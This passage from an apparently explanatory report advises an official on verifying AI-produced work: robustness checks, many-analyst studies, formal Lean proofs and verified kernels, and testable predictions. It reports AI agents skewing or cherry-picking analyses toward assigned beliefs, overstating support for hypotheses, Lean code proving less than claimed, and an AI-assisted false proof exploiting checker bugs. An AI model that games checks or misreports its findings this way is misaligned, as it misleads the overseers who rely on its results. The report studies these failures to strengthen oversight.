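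Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, checked 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share their data and code. Under alternative analyses, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, and the median effect was 99% of the published size. More experienced teams found the results less robust, so the official should consider who chooses the alternative analyses.

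The 99% looks much better than the SCORE replications on new data, in which the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The two projects covered different papers, but we should expect a gap even for the same papers, because if the original sample happened to be unusual, that affects every analysis of it. Trying other analyses therefore can't replace collecting new data.

### AI agents with opinions

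Many-analyst studies used to be rare because they took so much work. One in finance needed 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of labour. AI agents can now do something similar for a few dollars per analysis, which makes it easier to check a result but also easier to search for a convenient one.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether giving an agent an opinion would change its findings. They chose four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, short paragraphs that told the agent what it believed. On immigration, one persona wanted much tougher laws and the other much looser ones. Both kinds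 of agent got the same data and the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither kind was told to reach a particular result.

Each agent, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds and saw the results of each round before planning the next. It then chose one of its 100 specifications as its finding. There were 20 agents for each of the eight personas, which gave 160 findings.

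On all four questions, the findings leaned towards what the agents had been told to believe. On immigration, the two camps' average estimates differed by 0.020, a disagreement of two percentage points about how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one point. This was 72% of the 0.028 gap between human researchers with opposing views in the Breznau data. The agents' gap in statistical significance was about nine times the human one. When the team shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which left no real effect to find, the camps still differed by 0.008.

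Reviewers seldom objected to these analyses. An AI reviewer from another company passed 137 of the 160 findings (86%), and the results above include only those. The team also had three people with PhD-level statistical training review each of 40 findings, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78%). These reviewers read a summary like one in a published paper, without the agent's other 99 specifications. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so someone who wanted a respectable study that gave the answer they wanted could commission 100 for about $168 and publish one that did.

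The agents' logs show how the bias arose. Opposing personas got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap grew as the agents moved towards methods that suited their personas, and grew again when they chose a finding. In one case, two agents got almost the same slightly negative estimate from a simple model and reacted differently, though either reaction would look sensible in a report. The anti-immigration agent took the estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the pro-immigration agent blamed differences between countries and planned a model that would remove them.

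The comparison with human researchers is less secure. The human figure comes from the data in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026). That paper reported that researchers' views on immigration policy were linked to their results. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) found a coding error that had in effect dropped 80 results from four teams, all of which contradicted the claim. Once they corrected it, the link was no longer statistically significant. The gap between the agents doesn't depend on the human data, but the 72% does. If the real human gap is smaller than 0.028, the agents may have been more partisan than the human researchers.

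### Why another study found almost no effect

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same survey on immigration and got a different result. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each, with newer models. In some runs, the prompt began by telling the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The agents then seemed to choose somewhat different methods; for example, Claude Code tended to include more countries. But both agents' average estimates barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The number of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance.

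The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the agents saw results at different stages. Alizadeh and colleagues had their agents write a plan before running anything and then carry it out as written. The agents with opposing personas saw results after every round. In the first round, before they had seen any results, their beliefs also made almost no difference.

Alizadeh and colleagues also averaged all the models in a run, whereas Miao and colleagues counted only the one the agent chose, which leaves more room for cherry-picking. That can't be the whole explanation, because the averages in Miao and colleagues' persona study had also diverged by the tenth round. The persona prompts were stronger, telling agents to recall their perspective before every round and to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible. The agents in Alizadeh and colleagues' study knew that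 earlier research had found no general effect, which may have made them more cautious. That study also compared one belief with no stated belief. If opposite beliefs shift results by equal amounts in opposite directions, this comparison would show only half the gap between them.

Two other differences between the studies explain less than they seem to. Alizadeh and colleagues required every agent to analyse all six survey questions about welfare, but Miao and colleagues found a similar gap even when they specified in advance what every agent had to estimate. Newer models may be harder to sway, but the gap also appeared when Codex ran the persona analyses with GPT-5.4. Neither team tried the other's full set-up, so the explanation remains an inference.

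A third study fits it fairly well. Bertran and colleagues analysed 4,946 runs by AI analysts on three datasets, including the one on red cards. Describing a hypothesis to the agent as plausible or implausible changed the results only modestly, but telling it to look for support changed them a lot. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the most sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor that read the full transcripts rejected more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs and less than a quarter of the others, which narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not close it. An official's reviewers therefore have a better chance of catching a biased analysis if she obtains the complete log than if they see only a summary.

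The conclusion drawn from the estimates needs to be checked separately from the estimates themselves. Alizadeh and colleagues also told agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the number of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 18 out of 20. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. Twelve of Claude Code's plans had no rule for what would count as support, and at least ten of those runs declared the hypothesis supported. Similarly, among the 73 human teams in Breznau's study, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in the conclusions.

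### Measuring how unusual a result is

An evaluator who has the results of many specifications can work out how far the reported result lies from the rest. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which is the probability that a defensible analysis, drawn at random from a stated collection, gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one. The m-value compares different analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value is the probability that the same analysis would give a result at least this extreme on a new sample if there were no real effect.

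Suppose agents run 1,000 analyses of the speed-limit data, and 13 of them show a fall in injuries of 25% or more. The one-sided m-value is then 13/1,000, or 0.013. This version suits a claim whose direction was fixed in advance. The default version doubles the smaller tail, which gives 0.026, so reports should state which version they use. If the 1,000 analyses were independent, the margin of error on 0.013 would be about ±0.007. Analyses by the same agent tend to resemble each other, which makes the real margin wider.

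Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by human researchers on the immigration question, using 4,392 analyses by agents as the collection. If the human analyses had been typical of that collection, 5% would have had a two-sided m below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40% among statistically significant human analyses and 16.7% among statistically significant agent analyses. The team considers this consistent with substantial selective reporting. Selective reporting may not explain the whole difference, because about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, which could also produce unusual results.

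A claim can be true despite a low m-value, or false despite a high one. In the Chinese study of drinking and strokes, the comparison by genes was more trustworthy than the conventional one, yet it would have looked like an outlier among 1,000 conventional comparisons. If cities lowered their limits after unusually bad years and none of the 1,000 analyses allows for that, they all share the same error.

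### Who decides which analyses are reasonable?

The m-value depends on the mix of analyses in the collection. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 analyses use hospital records instead of police records, and all 13 extreme results come from those 20. If half of the analyses had used hospital records, and the same share of those had given extreme results, m would have been 0.325 instead of 0.013, and the claim would have looked ordinary.

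Whoever chooses the analyses can therefore influence the verdict. A supplier could add many near-copies of its own analysis, and an opponent could add weak analyses that would miss a real effect. Having experts screen the analyses removes some of this freedom. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, attribute part of the variation in many-analyst studies to avoidable pitfalls. In *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, an earlier version of their paper, Borjas and Breznau found that teams with strong views for or against immigration used methods that their peers rated lower, and that these methods contributed to the difference between the two sides' estimates.

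But experts don't agree on what to remove. In the persona study, the human reviewers' agreement score was only 0.30 out of 1. Screening also leaves a wide range of estimates. Of the 4,392 analyses that passed an AI review, 71% gave a negative estimate and the rest gave a positive one.

### Agents that copy and agents that list

AI analysts can also reach different results from the same data. *When AI Analysts Disagree*, by Ruijiang Gao and Steven Xiao, describes an experiment in which 150 Claude agents each received ten years of trading data for a large American share fund and tested six hypotheses about the market. The agents disagreed, often because of a single choice. Those that measured trading volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares typically found a fall of 4.6% a year. This choice explained 95% of the variation in their answers about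 volume. Both answers can be right, because the share price rose.

The agents then received written reviews from other AI agents. Many revised their work (42% changed a measure), but the spread of results hardly changed. After they saw the five top-rated reports, the spread fell by 80 to 99% among agents whose kind of measure converged. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were mostly imitating the reports. Agreement among agents that have read each other's work is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

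The agents also overlooked options. All 150 fitted the same general kind of trend, although 58% of the human teams in a similar study measured relative changes instead. The wording of the task may have encouraged the agents' choice. Agents from another company tended to make different choices, and 34 of 35 counted shares.

For each of the ten published papers mentioned earlier, Gao and Xiao used one agent to list the possible choices systematically. Before any estimates existed, a second agent rejected options that lacked a theoretical justification, were statistically invalid or merely duplicated another. A third ran the main combinations of the remaining options, producing 1,755 estimates, and a fourth checked the code. The table gives five of the results and, like the study, omits the papers' names.

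| Paper | Same direction as published | Same direction and statistically significant | What else the agents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | The effect was about half the published size |
| C | 95% | 3% | The published test was too confident, because whole areas had received the treatment together |
| E | 22% | 0% | The published result came from comparisons with groups that had already been treated |
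| F, main result | 100% | 67% | The result held in every specification of the form its authors preferred |
| J | 93% | 47% | Of the 91 significant specifications, 90 also showed an "effect" before the treatment |

In the alternative analyses, the direction of a result mostly held up better than its statistical significance. A loss of significance is weaker evidence against a paper than a change of direction, because it can simply mean that the alternative analysis uses less data. For Paper J, almost half the specifications supported the claim, but nearly all of those failed a basic test, so counting specifications isn't enough. In five of the ten papers, the data contradicted a specific statement in the paper about the robustness or soundness of its analysis. The ten papers were not a random sample, so they don't show how often published research is fragile.

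A model from another company repeated the whole assessment and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. On one of the others, the share of specifications that supported the published claim rose from 0% to 38% because the second model used a different significance test. On another, it rose from 10% to 46% because the second model left out an adjustment for a trend that predated the treatment. In every case Gao and Xiao observed, overlooking a choice made the paper look more robust, which is a good reason to combine lists of choices from several models.

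### A procedure for the official

With these results in mind, the official could test the 25% figure as follows.

1. She writes down the question and the rule for the verdict before anyone runs an alternative. For example, she might count the claim as supported if at least three-quarters of the specifications show a fall of 10% or more.
2. She gives the data, without the AI's report, to agents from at least two companies that can't see each other's work, and asks each to list the reasonable choices. Supporters and opponents of lower limits can add their own.
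3. Statisticians remove options that would not answer the question and merge near-copies, giving their reasons. They do this before seeing any results. If they disagree about an option, they keep it and mark it as disputed.
4. One script runs every remaining combination, and someone who did not write it checks it.
5. The official looks at how many specifications satisfy her rule, where the 25% falls among them, and which choice changes the results most. She also checks whether the disputed options change the verdict.
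6. The analyst reruns the specifications as if each city had changed its limit two years earlier than it did, using only records from before the real change. If injuries seem to fall then too, something other than the limit probably explains at least part of the 25%.

Suppose 1,900 of the 2,187 specifications show a fall of at least 10%, the median is 14%, and nearly all the results near 25% come from comparing each city with the single year before its change. The claim satisfies her rule, but the 25% figure depends on a doubtful baseline, because cities often make the change after a bad year. At 14%, she would expect the new limit to prevent about 17 injuries a year on the affected streets, compared with the 30 in the AI's report.

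## Checking a formal proof that no person can read

The official had to decide for herself which analyses of the injury data were reasonable. Purely mathematical claims leave less room for judgement, because they either follow from the stated assumptions or they don't. If the AI writes its proof in a formal language, a proof assistant can check every step, and she doesn't have to follow any of them. She still has to check that the statement the AI proved is the one she wanted proved.

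### How a proof assistant works

Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians, separates the statement of a theorem from its proof. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* gives a one-line example:

```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
```

The Lean proof of 1 + 1 = 2 is `rfl`, which means that both sides evaluate to the same value.

Longer proofs combine smaller ones. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a procedure that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A procedure that swaps the two halves of a pair therefore proves "if P and Q, then Q and P". A full proof object may contain millions of such pieces. A small program called the kernel checks that each piece proves what is needed at that point, and rejects the whole proof if any piece does not.

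The kernel checks a proof the same way however it was found. A lecture from MIT (2026) compares the proof object to a cryptographic certificate, since a person or an AI can search for it by any method and a small trusted program then checks it. The check is sound as long as the kernel has no bugs, but it is far from complete, because it can't confirm a correct argument until somebody has written it out in full.

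Formalizing a proof could once take years. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that formalizing his proof took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) that Claude had formalized a proof of that theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean.

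### Reading the statement

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Someone who trusts the kernel can skip the 13 million lines and read only the formal version of that sentence. But even a single line can be wrong. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), which sets out four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code:

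```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This means "for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> does not equal *c*<sup>*n*</sup>". The statement is false, though it looks like Fermat's theorem, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

Buzzard's first question is therefore whether the formal statement matches the informal one. People would soon notice the mistake in his example, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone tried to exclude zero by adding the condition *a* > 0 but typed *a* < 0, the theorem would cover no numbers, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of it.

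A formal proof can also be correct but prove less than the paper it comes with. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. In his Xena post, Buzzard counted 290 theorems with such code, and in about 38 of these cases (13%) the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claimed to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) found that many of the paired formal and informal versions differed in subtle or significant ways.

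The same thing happens on a small scale. *The Footprint Moved*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, describes the site's audit of its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, yet 13 statements on the site's pages were stronger than what the files proved.

Some statements are also very long. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of more than 100,000 definitions that people have checked, but it still lacks many advanced concepts. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines of new code. The statement of the theorem that classifies the basic building blocks of finite symmetry depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the most intricate of these definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that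 an AI proved it. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, but the proof offers little protection against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

### Compiling the code and comparing the theorem

The second question is whether the code compiles, meaning Lean can process all of it without an error. Buzzard tried this with the proof of Fermat's theorem and ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. He ran the code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. A ministry in his position should prefer a computer the AI's supplier does not control.

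Next, the evaluator has to confirm that the code proves the statement she read. Somewhere in millions of lines, an AI could redefine a term or add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. A tool called Comparator guards against this. According to its page on Reservoir, a directory of Lean software, the evaluator puts the bare statement in a "challenge" file and lists the axioms she permits. Comparator then checks that the AI's "solution" file proves that statement and uses no other axioms. Buzzard also looked for tricks by having an AI agent flag every line of the Fermat proof that was neither a definition nor a proof, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The agent returned about 100 lines, which defined a harmless shortcut.

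### A false proof that two checkers accepted

Buzzard's last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that exploited such a bug and that Lean accepted. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1.

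*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, explains what went wrong. When the kernel processed certain definitions nested inside other definitions, it failed to check some of their parts. Anyone who put a faulty expression there could prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the bug report. But nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, had also accepted the false proof. Nanoda did check the parts that the kernel skipped, but it had a different bug, which its developers had fixed only a week earlier. The false proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

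In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026), who created a rival proof assistant, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. De Moura's account, published two days later, partly answers this by reporting that a researcher at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This shows that the two programs usually fail in different places. But because the mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, they don't show how often a second checker would catch a false proof submitted as genuine.

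A second checker helps more against accidental errors than against false proofs built to pass both checkers. If two checkers each miss 1% of accidental errors, and their bugs are unrelated, both will miss only one error in 10,000. An AI that searches for a false proof both will accept can succeed much more often than that, as the Collatz case showed. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug unless somebody asked it to. Nobody can count on that continuing, especially now that AI has become very good at finding such bugs.

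A better defence is a checker that comes with a proof of its own soundness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that con-leche's method can't accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes like the one in July. It does not rule out a bug in the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. The same bug is unlikely to exist in both languages' software.

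Claude's authorship matters less here than it would for an ordinary program, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof. This is still somewhat circular, since a bug in the official kernel could in principle have let through a false proof about con-leche. That is a good reason to keep using checkers by other authors as well.

Checkers can also be too strict. The Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* page lists an experimental checker's scores on the two qualities defined at the start of this report. The checker rejected all 49 bad proofs in the test set but failed to accept two of the 102 good ones.

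### Seventeen million lines in a day

All of these tools were available when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that every complex number at which the function equals zero has a real part of 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

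No paper accompanied the proof. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the code contained around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no explanatory comments. A prose version had grown past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. Yet within about a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct and as meeting all four of Buzzard's criteria. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, documents most of the checks.

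| Possible fault | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | Have experts in Lean and number theory read it | They had already vetted it as part of Mathlib |
| The code does not compile | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| The proof relies on an extra assumption | List every axiom behind it | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Someone has altered Mathlib | Compare its files with the official ones | All 8,322 identical |
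| The code proves a different theorem | Compare the theorem with a new file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib | Exact match in two separate tools |
| The official kernel has a bug | Run checkers that other people wrote, and verified ones | nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron accepted the proof |

A person has to read two lines, which state that for every complex number *s*, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Mathlib writes the excluded even numbers as −2(*n* + 1) for a natural number *n*. Whether the natural numbers include 0, the detail that spoiled Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem, matters here too, because −2 is on the list only if *n* can be 0.

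Most of the independent checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof instead of on Alpöge's code directly. Lean files can contain small programs that run while Lean compiles them, and a malicious one could tamper with a kernel running in the same process. One of the bugs that July was of this type (Lean, 2026). The community therefore had Lean write out the finished proof as a single 61.6 GB file. The file contains only data, so nothing in it can run and interfere with a checker. Dozens of people compiled the code themselves and got the same export, which they could confirm by comparing the file's hash.

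Exporting the proof also protected against a bug outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that Lean versions up to 4.33.1 could mark a very short, invalid proof of Fermat's theorem as checked, because of a mistake in how Lean handled text. Alpöge's library used version 4.33.1, so successful compilation alone would have been weaker evidence than it seemed.

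Checking the export took surprisingly little time. nanoda took 28 minutes on a large computer, and con-leche took just over three. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with the latest version of Lean declined the proof because they didn't support one of its definitions. This showed that those copies were incomplete and was no evidence of an error, and a newer con-leche accepted the proof the same day. The communities' statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier reported a day later that those runs had not finished. By then the official kernel had accepted every file of the compiled library and the other checkers had accepted the proof, so the unfinished runs gave little reason to doubt it.

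Claude helped at almost every stage. It found the proof, wrote con-leche and ran the checks that Sutherland published. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes how Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks from the original archive, but he used Claude too. If a single AI does all the work, its errors at different stages could share a cause. Nobody has to accept Claude's word, though, because anyone with a computer that has about 100 GB of memory can download the export and run nanoda, which Claude did not write.

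Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, mentions an ordinary proof that appeared on the same day, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also claimed to prove the hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Even if they had found none, the draft could still have been wrong. The checks on Alpöge's proof, by contrast, covered every step, although nobody can yet explain the whole argument.

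They also produced a result that is easier for outsiders to read. In 1984 Guy Robin showed that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when a certain inequality about divisors holds for every whole number above 5,040. The new proof, combined with an existing formal version of Robin's argument, establishes the inequality, and Comparator accepted the combination. For 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312, which is below the limit of just under 39,900. A person who has never heard of the zeta function can test such cases with a calculator and gain some assurance about what the theorem means.

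### Programs that the public relies on

A ministry depends on software, even if it rarely needs a theorem about prime numbers. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude, working with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines.

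Developers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing tries only some of the possible inputs, so it can miss a rare one that causes a crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover every input under 64 MB at 239 entry points, using a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs will finish normally without a crash or memory error. The work also uncovered bugs that years of testing had missed.

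A program proven never to crash can still give wrong answers. A benefits calculator, for example, might pay every family half of what the law provides. Proving that answers are right requires an exact description of the right answers, which sometimes exists. The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude also proved that the Linux version of zlib, a data compression program, follows its published technical standard.

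For most public software, someone has to write the description. For the traffic-light program from the beginning of this report, the official might ask for a proof that it never shows green to two crossing streams of traffic. A program that keeps every light red forever would meet this requirement. She could add that each stream must get a green light at least once every two minutes, but still forget pedestrians. A proof assistant can't detect missing requirements, so she should show the list to traffic engineers and road users before anyone starts on the proof. Whatever the list includes, the proof won't rule out a broken lamp, because it covers only the program.

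### Tax, benefits and elections

Parts of the law resemble computer programs, and *Catala: A Programming Language for the Law* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a language for writing them as code. A lawyer and a programmer go through a statute together and write the matching code beneath each article, so that a lawyer can later compare the two. The researchers translated a US tax rule on the sale of homes and the French system of family benefits, and in the process found a mistake in the French government's benefits software.

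Once the rules are in this form, an AI could prove facts about them that would interest a minister, for instance that no family loses money by earning more. One family that does lose money would disprove the claim. Suppose a benefit of €100 a month stops when earnings reach €2,000. A family that earns €1,999 has €2,099, and one that earns €2,000 has €2,000. The official can check this counterexample by hand. But finding out how many families turn down extra work for this reason would require data, which neither a proof nor a counterexample provides.

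Other legal terms are hard to translate into code. The US rule applies to a person's "principal residence", and if someone divides the year between two houses, a court may have to decide which one qualifies. The code has to take the answer as an input, and if a clerk enters the wrong house, even a fully verified program will calculate the wrong tax.

Errors in vote counting can change who governs. In *An Analysis of New South Wales Electronic Vote Counting* (2017), Conway, Blom, Naish and Teague re-examined Australian local elections from 2012, in which the count involved some random selection of ballots. They found that a software error had cut one candidate's chance of winning a seat from 91% to about 10%, and she lost. In *Vote Counting as Mathematical Proof* (2015), Pattinson and Schürmann had proposed software that outputs a certificate with the result, listing each step of the count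 and the rule that justifies it. A losing party can then check the certificate with its own program, though the party would still have to make sure that the ballots were genuine and that the electronic records matched them.

Claims about seat allocation show how a true theorem can mislead. Under the D'Hondt method, which many countries use, each seat goes in turn to the party with the highest value of its votes divided by one more than the seats it already has. It is easy to prove that a party with more votes never gets fewer seats than a smaller one, because the larger party is ahead whenever both divide by the same number. An AI could formalise this in minutes, and a minister might repeat it on television. But the theorem covers only a single district, as this invented election with three seats per district shows:

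| District | Votes for A | Votes for B | Seats for A | Seats for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5,100 | 4,900 | 2 | 1 |
| Centre | 5,100 | 4,900 | 2 | 1 |
| South | 4,000 | 6,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Whole country | 14,200 | 15,800 | 5 | 4 |

Party B won more votes nationally but fewer seats. An official who read the formal statement closely would see that it mentions only one set of votes and one set of seats.

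Theorems can also clarify what people disagree about. Tobias Nipkow has used a proof assistant to check Arrow's impossibility theorem. According to the theorem, no method for combining voters' rankings of three or more options into one group ranking can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that sound fair. A government can't dispute the proof, but deciding which of the conditions to give up is a value judgement.

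### Theorems about a model economy

Economists often argue from mathematical models, so an AI could attach a formal proof to a claim about economic policy. For example, a model might describe a town where the first worker an employer hires adds €29.90 an hour to output and each further worker adds 10 cents less, so that the hundredth adds €20. One worker will accept 10 cents an hour, a second wants 20 cents, and so on up to the hundredth, who wants €10. The government then introduces a minimum wage of €18 an hour.

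If many employers compete for workers, they hire 150 people at €15 before the minimum wage and 120 afterwards, so employment falls. If the town has only one employer, who must pay everyone the same, hiring an extra person means raising everybody's pay, so that employer stops at 100 people and pays them €10. Under the minimum wage, hiring an extra person no longer raises the others' pay, so the employer hires 120 and employment rises.

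Both results are theorems that a kernel would accept. If the AI's report contained only the one about competing employers, the official could verify every step and still get the effect of the policy backwards. To decide which theorem applies, she needs data on how many employers people in her country can realistically choose from and on what happened to jobs when wages rose elsewhere, and those data need their own checks.

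Earlier, the official had to notice for herself what the AI had left unstated. A formal proof helps with this because the kernel accepts a conclusion only if it follows from the assumptions in the theorem and the permitted axioms, so the AI can't rely on an unstated assumption. Someone still has to read the definitions, where an assumption such as "employers compete" may appear among hundreds of lines. The official can ask the AI to list the assumptions in plain language, with the place where each appears in the code, and have an economist check that list against the code.

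She should also make sure that the assumptions can all be true together. If they contradict each other, any conclusion follows, so the kernel will accept a proof that the minimum wage doubles employment and also a proof that it eliminates all jobs. To rule this out, she can ask for an example that satisfies every assumption at once, such as a set of wages and job numbers, and have the kernel check it. For the model with many employers, she could use the town with 150 workers at €15. This would show that the assumptions are consistent, but not that they describe any real town.

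## Drawing testable predictions from a conclusion

Only data can show which theorem about the minimum wage applies to a real country, or whether the AI's claim about speed limits is true. So far the official has tested the 25% estimate only on records that existed when the AI wrote its report. She can also use the estimate to predict future injuries, then compare the prediction with the number that occur.

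### Risky predictions

Some successful predictions support a theory much more than others. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) argued that a success should count only if, without the theory, we would have expected something else. He compared Einstein's theory of gravity with Alfred Adler's psychology. Einstein's theory implied that the Sun bends starlight by a definite amount, and the astronomers who measured this during a 1919 eclipse could have found a different amount. Adler's theory could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one.

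The psychologist Paul Meehl showed how easily researchers avoid the risk of a failed prediction. He pointed out that better measurements make theories harder to confirm in physics but easier to confirm in psychology (Meehl, 1967). A physicist predicts a particular value, and a more precise instrument is more likely to reveal a mismatch. A psychologist often predicts only that one group will score higher than another. Almost any two groups differ slightly, so a large enough study will find a difference, and about half the time it will be in the predicted direction even if the theory is worthless. Passing such a test at most doubles the odds that the theory is true. In a later paper, quoted in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), Meehl wrote that a theory earns credit by predicting what would otherwise be "damn strange coincidences".

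"Injuries will fall after the change" is a weak prediction, because even if the new limit did nothing, injuries would still fall in about half of all years, and more often after an unusually bad year.

### Turning the report into predictions

Suppose ten towns are about to lower the speed limit on streets where police have recorded an average of 187 injuries a year over the past five years. If the AI's estimate of a 25% fall is right, those streets should have about 140 injuries next year. A sceptical statistician thinks that most of the fall in earlier cities was a return to normal after bad years, and expects the lower limit to have only a small effect, leaving about 180 injuries.

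The official also asks what else should happen if the AI's explanation is correct. Lower limits are supposed to work by slowing drivers down, so speeds should fall too. Before the change, the AI and the sceptic each give probabilities (invented here, except in the first row, where they follow from the two forecasts if the count varies only by chance):

| Prediction | Source that settles it | Date | AI | Sceptic |
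|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 160 injuries on the affected streets | Police records | After 12 months | 95% | 6% |
| Average speed there falls by at least 3 km/h | Roadside sensors | After 3 months | 90% | 50% |
| Injuries there fall by at least 10 percentage points more than in similar towns with the old limit | Police records for both groups | After 12 months | 90% | 30% |
| Injuries on neighbouring streets rise by less than 5% | Police records | After 12 months | 70% | 50% |

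Without a date, the AI could always answer that the effect is still to come. Without a named source, the two sides could argue afterwards about whether to use police or hospital records. The sceptic's column shows which predictions are worth testing, since an outcome that both sides consider equally likely cannot favour either. The second row tests the AI's explanation, because if injuries fall but speeds don't, its number may be correct while its explanation is wrong.

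### What the count shows

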